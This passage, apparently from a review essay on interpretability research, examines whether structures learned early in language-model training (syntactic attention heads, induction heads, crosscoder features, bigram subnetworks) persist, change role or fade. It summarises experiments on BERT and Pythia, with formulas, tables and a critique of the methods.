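In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) applied the method to BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. Saphra, a co-author, gave Quanta this example of structure and function arising together. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical links. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head may connect "nests" with "ugly" and another with "builds". For each type of link, Chen and colleagues picked the head that followed it best, then counted how often that head's strongest attention went to the right word.

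This score jumped at the start of a steep fall in the loss, between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, the model began to improve on BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The model should give the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, for example "These patients do respect themselves" rather than "These patients do respect himself".

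To find out whether the grammatical ability depended on the heads, they trained on

$$L = L_{\text{mask}} + \lambda \sum \gamma(x_i, x_j),$$

where $L_{\text{mask}}$ is the ordinary loss, the sum covers all grammatically linked pairs of words, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention that any head places between the two. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the heads and a negative one promotes them. The results are averages over three random starts, and guessing would score 0.50 on BLiMP.

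| Training | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Heads suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Heads suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |
| Heads promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |

Models with the heads suppressed throughout never showed the sudden improvement in grammar, though they still scored above chance. This is good evidence that BERT needs the heads, or something close to them, to reach its normal level. The heads themselves may not be what matters, because the penalty discourages any head from attending to a word's grammatical neighbours for any purpose, and those neighbours are often the best clues to the word. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may affect a related factor, but note that whenever they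 shifted the point in training at which the heads formed, the improvement in grammar still came after it.

Suppressing the heads for only the first 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps, but the advantage was no longer significant at 300,000. Chen and colleagues think that the heads compete with another strategy, which relies more on distant words and less on word order. When they suppressed the heads, this strategy appeared at around 6,000 steps. If they lifted the penalty well before then, the heads formed sooner and more strongly than usual. If they waited until well after, the heads never rose suddenly. Lifting it while the other strategy was taking hold produced the worst models. Similarly, in-context learning could no longer emerge in the small transformers that trained too long on constrained recall. An early structure can therefore affect the final network by preventing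 another from forming, whether or not the early structure itself persists.

Across 25 BERT models trained from different random seeds, those with a higher score for grammatical attention were no better at grammar or at filling in masked words. Given the suppression results, the more likely explanation is that every ordinary model has enough grammatical attention heads and gains nothing from more. Without those results, this comparison would suggest that the heads are a side effect.

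### Removing the reward for copying

Researchers who use a penalty have to specify which structure to suppress. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, avoided this by removing the reason for the structure to form. They studied induction heads, the parts of a language model that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. These heads form suddenly during training, and some researchers suspected that other kinds of in-context learning depend on them.

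Şahin and colleagues trained two language models with 1 billion parameters. For one of them, they left out of the loss every position where the current word and the next had appeared together earlier in the text, which was 31.7% of the training data. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, and the altered model 13.3%. A third model, for which they left out the same number of positions at random, scored 93.5%. The altered model therefore copied poorly because of which positions were left out, not because it had fewer positions to learn from.

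Şahin and colleagues then gave the models 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". The altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. On some of these tasks, the right answer appears among the examples in the prompt. When they excluded such examples, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. The ability also appeared at about the same time in both models.

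This kind of learning therefore doesn't require strong induction heads, although it might require weak ones. At the end of training, the altered model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, but not zero. A stricter version, which also left out near-matches, lowered accuracy by 89%. The model trained with this version still beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks where they differed significantly, again with matching answers excluded. The main comparison used one training run of each kind, though a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

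### Cells that help a network learn

A small neuroscience simulation comes closest to pure scaffolding, meaning a structure that helps a network learn but is not needed afterwards. In *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, Keskin (2026) trained networks of 2,000 neurons that communicate in brief spikes. Some had 40 extra cells, loosely modelled on a rare type of brain cell, that carried signals directly from input to output. With these cells, 49 of 50 networks learned the task. Without them, only 35 did, but those 35 ended up just as accurate. Removing the cells after training left 16 of 20 networks unchanged, slightly harmed three, and cut the last one's accuracy from 98.9% to 62.0%. A network can therefore come to depend on the scaffolding, even though most did not.

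The comparison with language models is loose. The task was to tell two kinds of artificial spike pattern apart, and Keskin built the helpful cells into the network, whereas a language model has to learn its features. Keskin also did not test whether any direct connection from input to output would have helped as much.

### Needed for learning or still in use

If a language model turned out as good as ever with the bigram rule blocked throughout training, the later mechanism would not need the rule to form. But an ordinary model does form the rule, and its later mechanism may well have grown out of it. Şahin and colleagues cite correlational evidence that some heads begin as induction heads and later take on other roles. Their own experiment shows that a model can reach the same ability by another route, but it doesn't show that ordinary models take that route. If blocking the bigram rule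 ruined the model instead, the rule might still be needed only during training and disappear by the end.

Ranadive and colleagues started the penalty at epoch 5, after the structure had formed. Starting late comes closer to testing whether the network is using the structure at that point. But the network continues training and can learn other ways to do what the structure did. Good final accuracy therefore shows that the network can manage without the structure, though a network trained without the penalty might still use it.

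Ablation tests more directly whether a network currently uses a structure, but it can make a useless structure look important. Chen and colleagues point out that other parts of the network may have learned to cancel the signal from a structure that is no longer useful, so ablating that structure alone can harm performance. This cancellation would not develop in a network that never formed the structure.

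Researchers can also encourage a structure to form. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short repeated sequences into the training text of language models with up to 1 billion parameters. Induction heads became more active, but the models did not consistently get better at learning from examples. Sabry and Belz then ablated the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer. Models trained on natural text alone had the largest relative losses, even though their induction heads had been less active.

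## Language models followed from checkpoint to checkpoint

Blocking a structure changes the model that researchers want to understand, so they compare checkpoints of a normally trained language model to find out what became of its early features. Most of this work uses Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released 154 checkpoints of each model, from the random weights at step 0 to the finished model at step 143,000. Each step covers about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the whole run covers nearly 300 billion.

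Comparing checkpoints requires a way to recognise the same feature in each. Suppose one direction in a middle layer responds to "New" at step 1,000 and a different direction responds to it at step 100,000. The old feature may have changed direction, or it may have disappeared while a new one formed. Training a separate feature dictionary on each checkpoint doesn't show which happened, because each dictionary lists its features in an arbitrary order, and two dictionaries can divide even identical activations into different features.

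### One list of features for several checkpoints

A *crosscoder* is a feature dictionary that learns from several checkpoints at once. All the checkpoints process the same text, and the crosscoder takes the activations $x_c$ of one layer from each checkpoint $c$. It merges them into a single list of feature strengths $f$, then uses that list to reconstruct the activations of every checkpoint:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}\,x_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^{c}_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^{c}.$$

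Feature $i$ therefore has one strength, $f_i$, for all the checkpoints, but a separate direction for each, given by column $i$ of $W^{c}_{\text{dec}}$. The length of that column is the feature's *decoder norm* at checkpoint $c$. Training minimises

$$\sum_c \|x_c - \hat{x}_c\|^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i\,\|W^{c}_{\text{dec},i}\|,$$

where the second term charges for every active feature in proportion to its decoder norms, and $\lambda$ sets the price.

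If a feature responds to "New" with strength 5, and its decoder norm is 1 at an early checkpoint and 0.1 at the last one, it contributes a vector of length 5 to the reconstruction of the early activations and one of length 0.5 to the reconstruction of the late ones. If the finished model no longer represented "New", a nonzero norm at the last checkpoint would make the reconstruction worse and add to the training penalty, so training would shrink that norm to nearly zero. A feature's decoder norms therefore show how strongly each checkpoint represents it.

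Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, checked this reading by training a separate probe at each checkpoint to detect when a given crosscoder feature was active. The probes made fewer errors where the decoder norm was high, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and norm. But neither a probe nor a decoder norm can show whether later layers use the feature, so unused residue can still have a large norm.

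### From word endings to grammar

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) looked for the features a model uses by combining a crosscoder with a measure of each feature's effect on a task. They applied crosscoders with 16,384 features each to the middle layers of three models with about a billion parameters each. For Pythia-1B, their main comparison used the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000.

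The task was subject–verb agreement. After "The octopi", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then stayed about level. So any change in the features between the last two checkpoints came with little visible improvement on the task.

They measured performance by

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{correct}),$$

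which is lower the better the model does. A feature's *indirect effect* is the value of $m$ with the feature set to zero minus its value in the intact model. Suppose the intact model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.2, and removing a feature changes these to 0.5 and 0.3. Then $m$ rises from −1.10 to −0.51, and the indirect effect is 0.59. A positive effect means that the feature supported the right answer. Removing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients at ten points between a feature's normal value and zero.

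The *Relative Indirect Effect*, or RelIE, then compares a feature's effects at different checkpoints. For feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$ it is

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|},$$

so each feature's values add up to 1. Some of the results for Pythia-1B:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
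| "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early features respond to particular words and endings, and the later ones to whole grammatical classes. The "-ans" detector is a plausible example of a superseded feature, because it identifies some plural subjects by their spelling and a general plural-noun detector can identify many more.

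#### Shares and sizes

Each number is a share of one feature's total, so numbers can be compared within a row but don't give the size of any effect. At the end of training, the "-ans" detector had 28% (0.15/0.53) of its original effect left, and the "man" detector had 88%. The table doesn't show whether the "man" detector ever mattered more than the "-ans" detector, because effects of 0.52 and 0.46 give almost the same shares as effects ten times as large.

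A feature can also keep its share while becoming a minor part of the model. Suppose an old feature has an effect of 0.2 at both the first and last checkpoints, while the total contribution of all features grows from 0.5 to 4. Its shares are equal, but its part of the total has fallen from 40% to 5%. The formula also ignores signs, so a feature that helped at first and later did equal harm would have equal shares.

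Bayazit and colleagues set average effects below 0.1 to zero, so a feature with a share of 0.00 may still have had a small effect. This cutoff is reasonable for most purposes, but a retained side mechanism may well have an effect this small.

#### How much of the early set was left

Overall, they found that the low-level detectors that matter most early on largely fade, while more abstract ones take over. Among the 100 features with the largest effects, many were important at both 4 and 286 billion tokens. Few were important at 1 and 286 billion but not in between, and most of these were hard to interpret, often responding to apparently random tokens, punctuation or line breaks.

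Several of the most important early features faded but still contributed to agreement in the finished model, long after broader detectors had appeared. Bayazit and colleagues described the ten most important features at each checkpoint, 24 in all because of overlaps and the cutoff. Seven of these had a large share at 1 billion tokens. Judging by their shares, each of the seven kept between 28% and 88% of its early effect at the end of training. The list is short, however, and some early features outside it lost nearly all their effect.

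That rules out pure residue for these features, if the gradient estimates are right. Bayazit and colleagues also removed important features one by one and measured how the effect of removing each one changed between two checkpoints. These changes agreed well with RelIE (an average rank correlation of 0.945 in Pythia) and less well with the decoder norms (0.787), as one would expect if models carry some features that they hardly use.

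However, the measure can't distinguish a feature retained as a separate mechanism from one reused as part of another. An indirect effect includes everything that later layers do with a feature, so the "-ans" detector may support "are" on its own, or it may feed a later mechanism for plural subjects. The measure would also miss a dormant backup. The crosscoder itself missed part of the activations. Replacing the real activations with its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 at the first checkpoint and 0.54 at the last, so it could have missed the most at the last checkpoint.

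Of the other two models, OLMo-1B, which trained on about 3 trillion tokens, seemed to keep more of its surface-level features, including line-break detectors. BLOOM-1B trained on text in many languages and at first often had separate features for different languages. A detector for English main verbs, for example, had shares of 0.78, 0.14 and 0.07 at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues describe such features as merging into ones that work across languages.

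But a feature for the English word "that" still had a share of 0.24 at the last checkpoint, down from 0.35 at the first, while the shares of a feature for relative pronouns in five languages barely changed. The narrow feature and the broad one, which also covers "that", seem to have persisted together.

### When features form, turn and disappear

Three checkpoints provide little information about when changes happened. Ge and colleagues used 32 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000, to study the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 features. They found two main patterns. Some features already exist in the random network, and their decoder norms drop suddenly around step 128, recover, and then slowly decline. The others begin to form at around step 1,000 or later.

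Features of the first kind exist before training and fade during it, but many may never have had a learned function to lose. They can therefore be mistaken for remnants of earlier learning. Comparing the trained network with the untrained one helps identify them.

The model learns the bigram rule before step 1,000, so that period matters even more here. Ge and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions were from the frequencies of single words and word pairs in its training text. Both distances soon fell to low values, and the loss approached the lowest value a model can reach with those frequencies alone. Few of the later features existed at that point. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model first learns coarse statistics without forming distinct features, and that sparse features come afterwards.

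If that is right, the bigram rule is older than most of the features that a crosscoder follows, and may never appear on its list. Their search for features that respond to the previous word would also have missed it, because they excluded features tied to particular word pairs to find ones that work whatever the current word is. Their results on persistence therefore concern features that came after the bigram rule.

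Most of those features lasted well, keeping a decoder norm above 0.3 in more than 60% of the checkpoints. Of the 32 checkpoints, 11 come before step 1,000, when hardly any of these features existed. If the 60% refers to all 32, a feature that formed at step 1,000 had to be present at nearly every later checkpoint to exceed it. The count doesn't measure how much the model used a feature at those checkpoints.

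The features' directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most features turned almost at right angles to their earlier directions. They turned more slowly after that, and their final directions still resembled the ones they had just after the sharp turn. Bayazit and colleagues' first checkpoint comes before this turn and their second comes after it, so a fixed probe direction from the first would probably have missed features that their crosscoder could still follow.

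#### Features that take turns

Later features tend to be more complex, but the link is loose. In a sample of 100 features, a language model's complexity ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each feature peaked. In Pythia-6.9B, previous-token features arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Most induction features, which help to copy an earlier pattern, arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits with the way induction heads depend on information about previous tokens. Because the older features are reused in this way, we should expect them to last.

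Ge and colleagues also traced subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark the inserted phrase or the point where it ends. Three of these alternated in having the largest effect on the answer during training. Two of them detect the end of the phrase, one more accurately than the other. A feature that stopped having the largest effect was not necessarily gone for good.

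#### One concept under several numbers

Some apparent replacements are artifacts of the crosscoder, which can split the history of one concept across several features. Ge and colleagues found three features that all respond to long stretches of repeated text. Each exists for only one continuous period of training, then disappears abruptly and gives way to another. On a chart of decoder norms, this looks like two successive extinctions. But when the researchers looked for similar directions in crosscoders of different sizes, they found almost exactly one feature for this concept at each checkpoint after step 2,000, while the total number of separate features for it grew with the size of the dictionary.

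Feature splitting, in which one feature divides into pieces, is reportedly rare and mostly affects features that are active very often. The pieces differ slightly in what activates them, so the feature does change, but the change looks more like refinement than replacement.

Splitting might explain some of the strange rows in Bayazit and colleagues' table. The "man" detector had almost no effect at 4 billion tokens but regained 88% of its original effect by the end. The model may have lost the feature and relearned it, or the crosscoder may have listed nearly the same feature under another number at that checkpoint. Searching for similar directions there would help distinguish these possibilities, and any claim that a feature died should probably include such a search.

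### About fifty features that last

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) looked for features that persist and asked whether the model depends on them. They trained a separate dictionary for each of seven checkpoints, in four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They counted two features at neighbouring checkpoints as the same if their activity over 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5.

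They then selected features that lasted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0 and were active across a wide range of text. The smaller model had 51 of these and the larger had 49. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 37 of the 51 and 29 of the 49 were present. About a third were already weakly active in the random network.

Stecher and colleagues call this group the "carrier scaffold", though they mean a frame that stays in place.

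To test the group, they removed all its features from all four layers at once and measured how much the loss on ordinary text rose. They repeated this with two other sets of the same size. One contained features that had a similarly broad place in the network but had not lasted, and the other contained narrow features matched for how often they were active. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Features removed together | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
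|---|---|---|
| Persistent | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but not persistent | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

A rise of 0.90 means that the typical probability of the right token falls to about 41% of what it was. In the larger model, the persistent features mattered nearly four times as much as the broad ones that had not lasted, and the intervals are far apart. In the smaller model, the two intervals overlap a good deal, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than the averages suggest. Stecher and colleagues also report a ratio of about 91 between persistent and narrow features in the smaller model, but this ratio is meaningless because the figure for narrow features can't be distinguished from zero. In the larger model, narrow features mattered more than the broad ones that had not lasted.

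#### Where the damage comes from

To find out which of the 51 features the smaller model depends on, Stecher and colleagues split them by how easily a language model could describe them. Removing the 19 features that were hardest to label raised the loss by 0.91. Many of these respond to fragments of characters, replacement symbols for text with encoding errors, and similar artefacts. Removing the other 32, which respond to recognisable things such as word endings and words like "although" at the start of a sentence, raised the loss by 0.001.

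These figures allow a rough version of the double-ablation test. Removing the other 32 features after the 19 hard-to-label ones brings the total to 0.90, or to 1.00 by another figure that Stecher and colleagues give. The second removal therefore adds between −0.01 and 0.09, which is far smaller than the uncertainty (the interval for the 19 runs from 0.06 to 2.55). So the readable features that lasted show no clear sign of being backups for the unreadable ones.

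On this measure, these features look like residue, although the average may hide effects on rare inputs, and the model may have backups for them among the thousands that stayed in place. The result still suggests that features can form early and last to the end without being necessary to the model, even when they belong to a group that proves important.

It is also doubtful that any of the 51 features have been superseded. Stecher and colleagues selected features that lasted, but did not check whether newer ones had taken over their functions. A feature that helps the model handle fragments of characters may have no successor, because nothing better is needed. In Pythia-160M, removing the whole group did more damage as training went on, whereas removing a declining mechanism would do less.

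#### Same trigger, different direction

The persistent features responded to much the same text at step 1,000 as at the end of training, but their directions had almost nothing in common with the final ones. This is consistent with the sharp turn that Ge and colleagues saw at about that time. When Stecher and colleagues put each feature's old direction into the dictionary for the finished model, the loss rose by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than when they removed the features.

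A feature can keep detecting the same thing while the direction of its output changes. Later layers read particular directions, so a signal in the wrong direction is useless to them and may do harm. But the feature may still have the same function. If all of a layer's directions rotate together and the later layers adapt, every feature's direction changes while the computation stays the same. Following an old mechanism therefore requires tracking both what activates the feature and what reads it.

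The study also reports that by the end of training, 64% of active features in the smaller model and 53% in the larger belonged to a hierarchy under the persistent ones. The hierarchy is based on when features are active, so a link means that a narrow feature tends to be active on text where a broader one is active too. When a feature for "York" is active, for example, a feature for place names would usually be active as well. These links don't establish that newer features are built from older ones. The narrow feature might be computed from the broad one or directly from the input, and distinguishing the two would require intervening on the connection between them.

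#### How many early features survive?

Ge and colleagues found that most features last once they form, but Stecher and colleagues found that many early features do not. Of the features active at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, 43% of the most broadly active quarter survived to the end of training, compared with only 0.6% of the most narrowly active quarter. The two studies start from different features, because at step 1,000 the later features are only beginning to form and many of the existing ones come from the randomly initialized network.

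Their methods also err in different directions. Separate dictionaries can fail to match a narrow feature that is still present because one of them happened not to learn it. A crosscoder uses one pattern of activity for all checkpoints, so it tends to show features as persisting, except where it splits a concept. Repeating the matching with two dictionaries for the same checkpoint would show how many features seem to "die" when the model has not changed, which would help correct the 0.6% figure.

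### Why single and joint ablations disagree

Stecher and colleagues found that broad features looked no more important than narrow ones when judged one at a time. Large differences appeared only when they removed whole groups of features. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature separately and found that much of the early set of features fades. These findings can both be right.

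One possible explanation is redundancy. If several features carry the same signal, removing one may have almost no effect on performance, while removing them all harms it, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Removing features from four layers at once also leaves later layers less able to compensate.

How often a feature is active also matters. Stecher and colleagues measured each feature's damage per activation, and their broadest features in Pythia-410M were active about five times as often as the narrow ones. Even without redundancy, equal damage per activation would then produce about five times the total damage. Frequency can't fully explain the comparison with their narrow control features, though, because they matched those for frequency. Comparing the joint damage with the sum of the single effects on the same text, as Gong and colleagues did for the name-copying heads, would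 separate redundancy from simple addition.

The two studies also measured different behaviour. Bayazit and colleagues scored about 3,600 short examples of agreement, where a feature for broken characters is no use. Stecher and colleagues scored ordinary text from a large collection, where such characters do appear. A feature can easily be worthless on the first measure and important on the second. Conversely, the "-ans" detector may help with agreement but barely change the average loss.

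Removing fifty features at once also risks disrupting the network in general. Stecher and colleagues guard against this by matching groups on the number of features, though a more strongly active group will still disturb the network more. A test of persistence would pick features whose role a known successor has taken over, remove them together, and score the network on inputs where the old and new rules disagree. Neither study combined these steps. Ge and colleagues came closest to the joint removal. They could break performance on agreement and similar tasks at many checkpoints by removing a few tens of the most important features, but they ranked those features by their average effect over all checkpoints, which mixes old mechanisms with new.

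### Heads that change their work

Researchers can divide a network into features or attention heads. Heads are much easier to follow because each one is a block of weights that stays in the same place throughout training, although what it computes can change completely.

Tigges and colleagues followed the circuits for several simple tasks, such as completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Once a model could do a task, the overall algorithm stayed the same, but the heads that carried out its steps changed. One head could stop copying names while another started, so the model kept the function even though the original head lost it.

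In other cases, attention heads change function during training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with *function-vector heads* in 12 language models. Function-vector heads produce a compact code for the task shared by the examples in a prompt, such as "give the capital of this country". Through ablations, they found that learning from a few examples depends mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. They also found that many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

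Here the component persists but its function changes. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps the model learn the more complex mechanism. Şahin and colleagues' models learned from examples nearly as well with much weaker induction heads, which suggests that strong induction is at most one route to that mechanism. By contrast, the second-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' small transformers kept doing nearly the same thing as part of a new strategy.

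A head that takes on a new function might still perform some of its old one. Heads are large enough to hold several features, and one that mostly encodes the task may still copy repeated tokens when nothing else in the prompt is informative. Ablating the whole head removes both functions, so the resulting damage can't be attributed to either. Testing whether induction survives as a secondary mechanism would require separating the directions the head uses for copying from those it uses for the task, and removing only the copying directions.

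## Old mechanisms in finished and fine-tuned language models

The bigram rule may never appear in a crosscoder's list of features. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for it in the weights instead. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about a billion parameters, and in each one they found a small set of weights that still predicts like a bigram model when all the others are set to zero.

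### A bigram model inside the weights

The method leaves the trained weights alone and learns a mask over them. Each weight gets an adjustable number, which a smooth function turns into a multiplier between 0 and 1. The function becomes steeper as the mask trains, so nearly all the multipliers end up close to 0 or 1, and the mask becomes a list of weights to keep. Training minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(P,\ \text{masked model}\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\|M\|_1}{|M|},$$

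where the first term measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the bigram probabilities $P$, and the second charges a price $\lambda$ for the share of weights that the mask $M$ keeps. The mask doesn't cover the *embeddings*, the two matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores, so every subnetwork has these in full.

Chang and Bergen then compared the masked models with a real bigram model on ordinary web text, using each token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave it. With the best masks, every model's surprisals had a correlation above 0.95 with the bigram model's, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the full models. Keeping more than about 10 million weights improved the correlation little, whatever the model's size. In Pythia-1B, 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those in its layers, were enough for a correlation of 0.959.

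The feed-forward part of the first layer holds the largest share of these weights. This is a sensible place for a bigram rule because feed-forward layers process each position separately and the rule depends only on the current token. In the full models, the first layer also accounts for much of the shift from the current token to the next one. In GPT-2 large, it reduces the typical rotation between the activations and the model's final activations from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees.

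Removing the subnetwork from the full model raised the loss drastically, and the damaged models repeated a single frequent token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. The full model therefore still uses the subnetwork. If these weights only made "York" slightly more likely after "New", the newer mechanisms should still produce sensible text without them. The rest of the model apparently depends on these weights, either because later layers use the bigram prediction or because the same weights also do other work. Some of the damage could be due to the size of the removed weights, since the random sets matched the subnetwork in the number of weights but not in their magnitude.

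Chang and Bergen found further evidence that the bigram subnetwork is important when they trained a second kind of mask to reproduce the full model's predictions with as few weights as possible. The smallest resulting subnetworks made predictions closer to a bigram model's than to the full model's. In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork that kept 0.93% of the weights contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

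### Survivor or necessary part

A bigram subnetwork in a finished model need not be left over from early training, because a model that had skipped the bigram stage might well contain one too. Every language model has to start from the current token, and when predicting the second token of a text, it can do no better than the bigram ratio.

Chang and Bergen trained masks at 16 checkpoints of Pythia-1B and found bigram subnetworks long after the full model had stopped predicting like a bigram model. The subnetworks matched bigram predictions best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's own predictions had come closest to bigrams. After that, a subnetwork needed more weights to match bigram predictions equally well. Chang and Bergen estimate that the correlation for a subnetwork of 500,000 weights fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the end of training. The subnetwork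 also spread out, and by the end 17.9% of it was in attention layers. They suggest that the model adapts some of these weights to make finer predictions, which makes the plain bigram rule harder to extract.

But they trained a new mask for each checkpoint, so the results show only that some bigram subnetwork existed throughout. Different weights may have carried it at different times. The subnetwork's location doesn't show when it formed either, because masks trained on the random network at step 0 also favoured the first feed-forward layer.

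A comparison with random weights further weakens the case that older mechanisms survive. The table gives the best correlation with bigram surprisals for different combinations of trained and random parts of the model. The GPT-2 model is a retrained copy.

| What comes from the trained model | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Embeddings only, with random layers | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
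| Nothing | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Embeddings only, with all layer weights at zero | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |

Random layers did about as well as trained ones, as long as the embeddings came from the trained model. The last row shows that the direct path from input to output doesn't hold the whole bigram rule, so the layers contribute something. The layers apparently don't need training to do this, because masking random weights can produce a suitable computation.

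Choosing which weights to keep can itself store information. Keeping or dropping each of Pythia-1B's 805 million layer weights takes 805 million yes-or-no decisions, more than enough to store bigram statistics. Even choosing just 1.4 million of those weights can store about 15 million bits, or nearly two megabytes. A subnetwork that closely matches bigram statistics is therefore weak evidence that the model itself contained the bigram rule.

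The table comes from masks with no penalty for keeping weights, and such masks usually kept about half of them. It doesn't show that random layers also contain a match as small as 0.17%. Chang and Bergen acknowledge that their method might be too strong a probe, and they don't claim that the full model makes hidden bigram predictions. Their evidence that the subnetwork matters comes more from the ablations.

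The finished model depends on weights from which a researcher can build a bigram model, but no one has proven that the early rule survives. A direct test would find the subnetwork at step 4,000 and remove the same weights from the finished model. It would also compare the difference between masks from two checkpoints with the difference between two masks from the same checkpoint, which shows how much masks vary when the model hasn't changed.

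### Losing the behaviour without losing the rule

Researchers can also look for an early rule by checking whether the network still behaves as it did early in training. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) showed that image classifiers first rely on simple statistics of the pictures, such as averages and how pairs of values vary together, and only later on more complex ones, which the paper calls the distributional simplicity bias. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens to the early behaviour by training networks on real data and testing them throughout on artificial data that contained only the simple statistics.

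Image classifiers mostly lost their early reliance on simple statistics. Early in training, they did well on artificial pictures that shared a class's averages and covariances but were otherwise as random as possible. By the end, they often did worse than chance on these pictures. Belrose and colleagues also edited real pictures so that, for example, an aeroplane had the simple statistics of a truck. After about 1,000 training steps, one kind of network assigned more than 40% of the edited pictures to the class whose statistics they had been given, compared with 10% expected by chance. This effect later faded too. On very simple datasets, such as handwritten digits, the networks kept most of the early behaviour, probably because simple statistics are enough to produce realistic pictures there.

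Language models behaved differently. Belrose and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on text generated from a bigram model. The loss reached a low point between training steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. This looks as if the models had lost the bigram rule and then regained it.

More likely, the models had found a new way to handle such text. In the largest model, Pythia-12B, the loss at early checkpoints was about the same at every position. After step 8,000, it fell as the text went on, which suggests that the model was picking up the word-pair statistics from the text in front of it. This is in-context learning, which can produce the same answers as the old rule without using it. Belrose and colleagues call their evidence for this correlational. Comparing checkpoints by their average loss over all positions could have made in-context learning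 look like persistence of the old rule.

In the smaller models, the loss rose again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that all models learn the simple statistics first and that better features then eclipse them, but that larger models have enough capacity to keep the early features as well. Olah's idea of crowded niches would predict something similar, but no one has directly tested either idea here.

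A model can get worse at predicting bigram text while keeping its bigram rule. Suppose the old rule still adds 2 to the score of "York" after "New", and a newer mechanism infers the topic. Text generated from bigram statistics has no topic, but if the newer mechanism infers one anyway and adds 3 to the score of another word, the model gets the answer wrong even though the old rule works as before. Pythia-1B's bigram subnetwork kept improving until about step 4,000, well after Pythia models had started to do worse on bigram text. Better embeddings may account for much of that improvement, given how well random layers did with trained embeddings.

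### Many small rules for arithmetic

The bigram rule has an obvious successor, because a model that uses the whole sentence predicts better. Arithmetic in language models seems to involve no such succession. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operation to the last position, and feed-forward neurons in the middle and late layers then raise the score of the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for most of the performance.

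Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. The model outputs 158 because many rules each raise that number's score a little, not because any single rule determines the answer. Removing all the neurons for one kind of rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%.

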